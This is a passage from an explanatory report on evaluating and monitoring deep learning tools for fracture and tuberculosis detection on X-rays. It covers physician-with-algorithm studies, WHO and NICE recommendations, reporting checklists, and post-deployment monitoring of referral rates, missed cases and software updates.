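|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 7 | 86 |
| Physician with the algorithm | 1 | 43 |

The algorithm alone was 91% accurate, so the physicians must have overruled many of its mistakes. As in an ensemble, the combination works because the physicians and the algorithm make different errors. This is probably the most encouraging result for small projects, since a network can help a doctor without being more accurate than one. But in a before-and-after comparison, some of the gain can come from seeing the images a second time, and physicians who know they are in a study may check the algorithm's suggestions more carefully than they would on a busy night.

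Another study is closer to daily practice but shows less about the benefit. *How Can a Deep Learning Algorithm Improve Fracture Detection on X-rays* tested an existing algorithm, with no local training, on X-rays of 125 patients who came to a French emergency department with limb injuries in May 2019. The algorithm found 24 of the 25 patients with fractures and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100, so 63% of its positive results were right. Its sensitivity was 96%, with an interval from 80% to 99% because only 25 patients had fractures. The study used the clinicians' own diagnoses to determine who had a fracture, so it would have counted a fracture that they had all missed and the algorithm found as a false alarm. It therefore could not have shown that the algorithm improves on the clinicians' diagnoses.

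A tool can also help by changing the order in which doctors read X-rays. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* simulated this with the Google network and found that reading the highest-scoring images first cut the average wait for an abnormal tuberculosis X-ray by 21% to 28%. The simulations assumed that every X-ray takes equally long to read, and the paper found that the benefit shrinks if abnormal ones take longer, as they probably do.

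None of these designs shows whether patients end up better off. A randomised trial could, for example by giving doctors the tool on randomly chosen days and comparing missed fractures, unnecessary scans and delays to surgery on days with and without it. In 2022, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues wrote that almost no clinical trials had examined how test results carry over into practice, where computer-aided diagnosis had often disappointed after promising early tests. They planned a randomised trial of their own network as the next step.

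### What official bodies accept

Since 2021, WHO has said that tuberculosis programmes may use software in place of human readers to interpret digital chest X-rays (WHO, 2021). This recommendation applies only to screening and triage of people aged 15 and over. It is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. WHO maintained it in a 2025 guideline (WHO, 2025).

The evidence came from independent evaluations of three commercial products: CAD4TB, Lunit Insight CXR and qXR. Evaluations qualified only if the developers had no access to the test X-rays. The evaluators set each product to 90% sensitivity and compared its specificity with that of human readers. The experts who judged the results did not know which product was which. Results varied widely between settings for both software and people, and overlapped so much that the experts saw little difference. They also thought the comparison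 might understate the software's value, because many clinics have no trained radiologist and rely on less skilled readers.

WHO limits its recommendation of the software to detecting tuberculosis of the lungs on frontal X-rays, and to products that do at least as well in external validation as the original three. Its experts also considered it a drawback that the software cannot detect other lung diseases, which a human reader would notice. EATG reports that WHO approved six products in June 2025 after a new independent evaluation.

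These decisions concern accuracy. WHO (2024), a draft of the requirements for manufacturers, states that they do not cover clinical utility, meaning whether the software benefits a given population. Health ministries and programme managers have to establish that through separate studies. The draft requirements also include quality certificates, a hazard analysis and a record of every version, which a university group with a few hundred images could hardly supply. Approval of a commercial product does not support a small ensemble for the same disease, because the evaluators tested the finished product, not the general approach.

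For fractures, regulators and advisers have mostly accepted tools that assist a doctor. Jones and colleagues' results supported the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance of a system that helps clinicians find fractures in some of the 16 body parts the study tested. In January 2025, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) conditionally recommended four commercial products for urgent care: BoneView, Rayvolve, RBfracture and TechCare Alert. Hospitals may use them while collecting further evidence, and a health professional still looks at every X-ray.

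### What studies ought to report

Several checklists now cover the gaps that make small ensemble studies hard to judge:

| Checklist | Purpose | Requests that small ensemble studies often leave unmet |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting prediction models | Reasons for the sample size; calibration; results for important groups of patients |
| CLAIM (2020, updated 2024) | Reporting AI studies of medical images | Whether the data were split by image, patient or hospital; testing on outside data; an analysis of errors |
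| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting tests of diagnostic accuracy | How patients were selected; whether the threshold was fixed beforehand; counts of correct and wrong results |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging the risk of bias in prediction models | Enough patients with the disease; allowance for overfitting; patients who resemble the intended ones |

The counts alone would have resolved the contradiction in Qin and colleagues' results, and a reader can use them to recalculate the predictive value for any prevalence. However, a checklist cannot improve the data, so a study can report its test set in full and still have a biased one.

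### Monitoring after introduction

A hospital can most easily track the share of patients the tool flags, but small changes in that share are hard to interpret. At its average pace, the Manila project saw about 570 people in two weeks, so a true referral rate of 35% would often appear as 33% or 37%. The rise to 37.5% that prompted the first change of threshold could have been due to chance.

Automatic checks can also catch faulty images before the network scores them. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers a set of such tools, developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries.

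Confirmatory tests show what share of flagged patients have the disease. In Manila, this share was about 15% before the last threshold change and at least 17% after it. A falling share may mean the tool is raising more false alarms or the disease is becoming rarer.

Missed cases are the hardest to monitor, because nobody normally tests the people a tool has cleared. In the screening example with a prevalence of 1%, a programme that gave sputum tests to 1,000 cleared people would expect to find one case, far too few to estimate the sensitivity. It could also check the tuberculosis register for people diagnosed in the months after a negative result, although some of them will have fallen ill after the X-ray. Missed fractures are easier to monitor because they are more common, at about 1% of the images that Jones and colleagues' ensemble cleared. Where a radiologist later reads every X-ray anyway,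 the hospital only has to record any disagreements with the tool.

For software updates, WHO's draft requires manufacturers to list the changes between versions and to justify relying on evidence from an older one. A hospital can also keep a few hundred local X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and test every new version on them before switching. It has to update this collection when it replaces a scanner, so that the test images match those it now produces.

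All of this takes staff time. Liu and colleagues propose that developers and users share responsibility for safety monitoring. In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, Carnimeo reports interviews at the Manila project in which managers and staff stressed that they had to understand the software's limitations to set thresholds and compensate for its weaknesses. A company can assign people to this work for as long as it sells the product, but a research group whose funding ends with publication usually cannot. A hospital that adopts such a group's ensemble should first decide who will do the monitoring.
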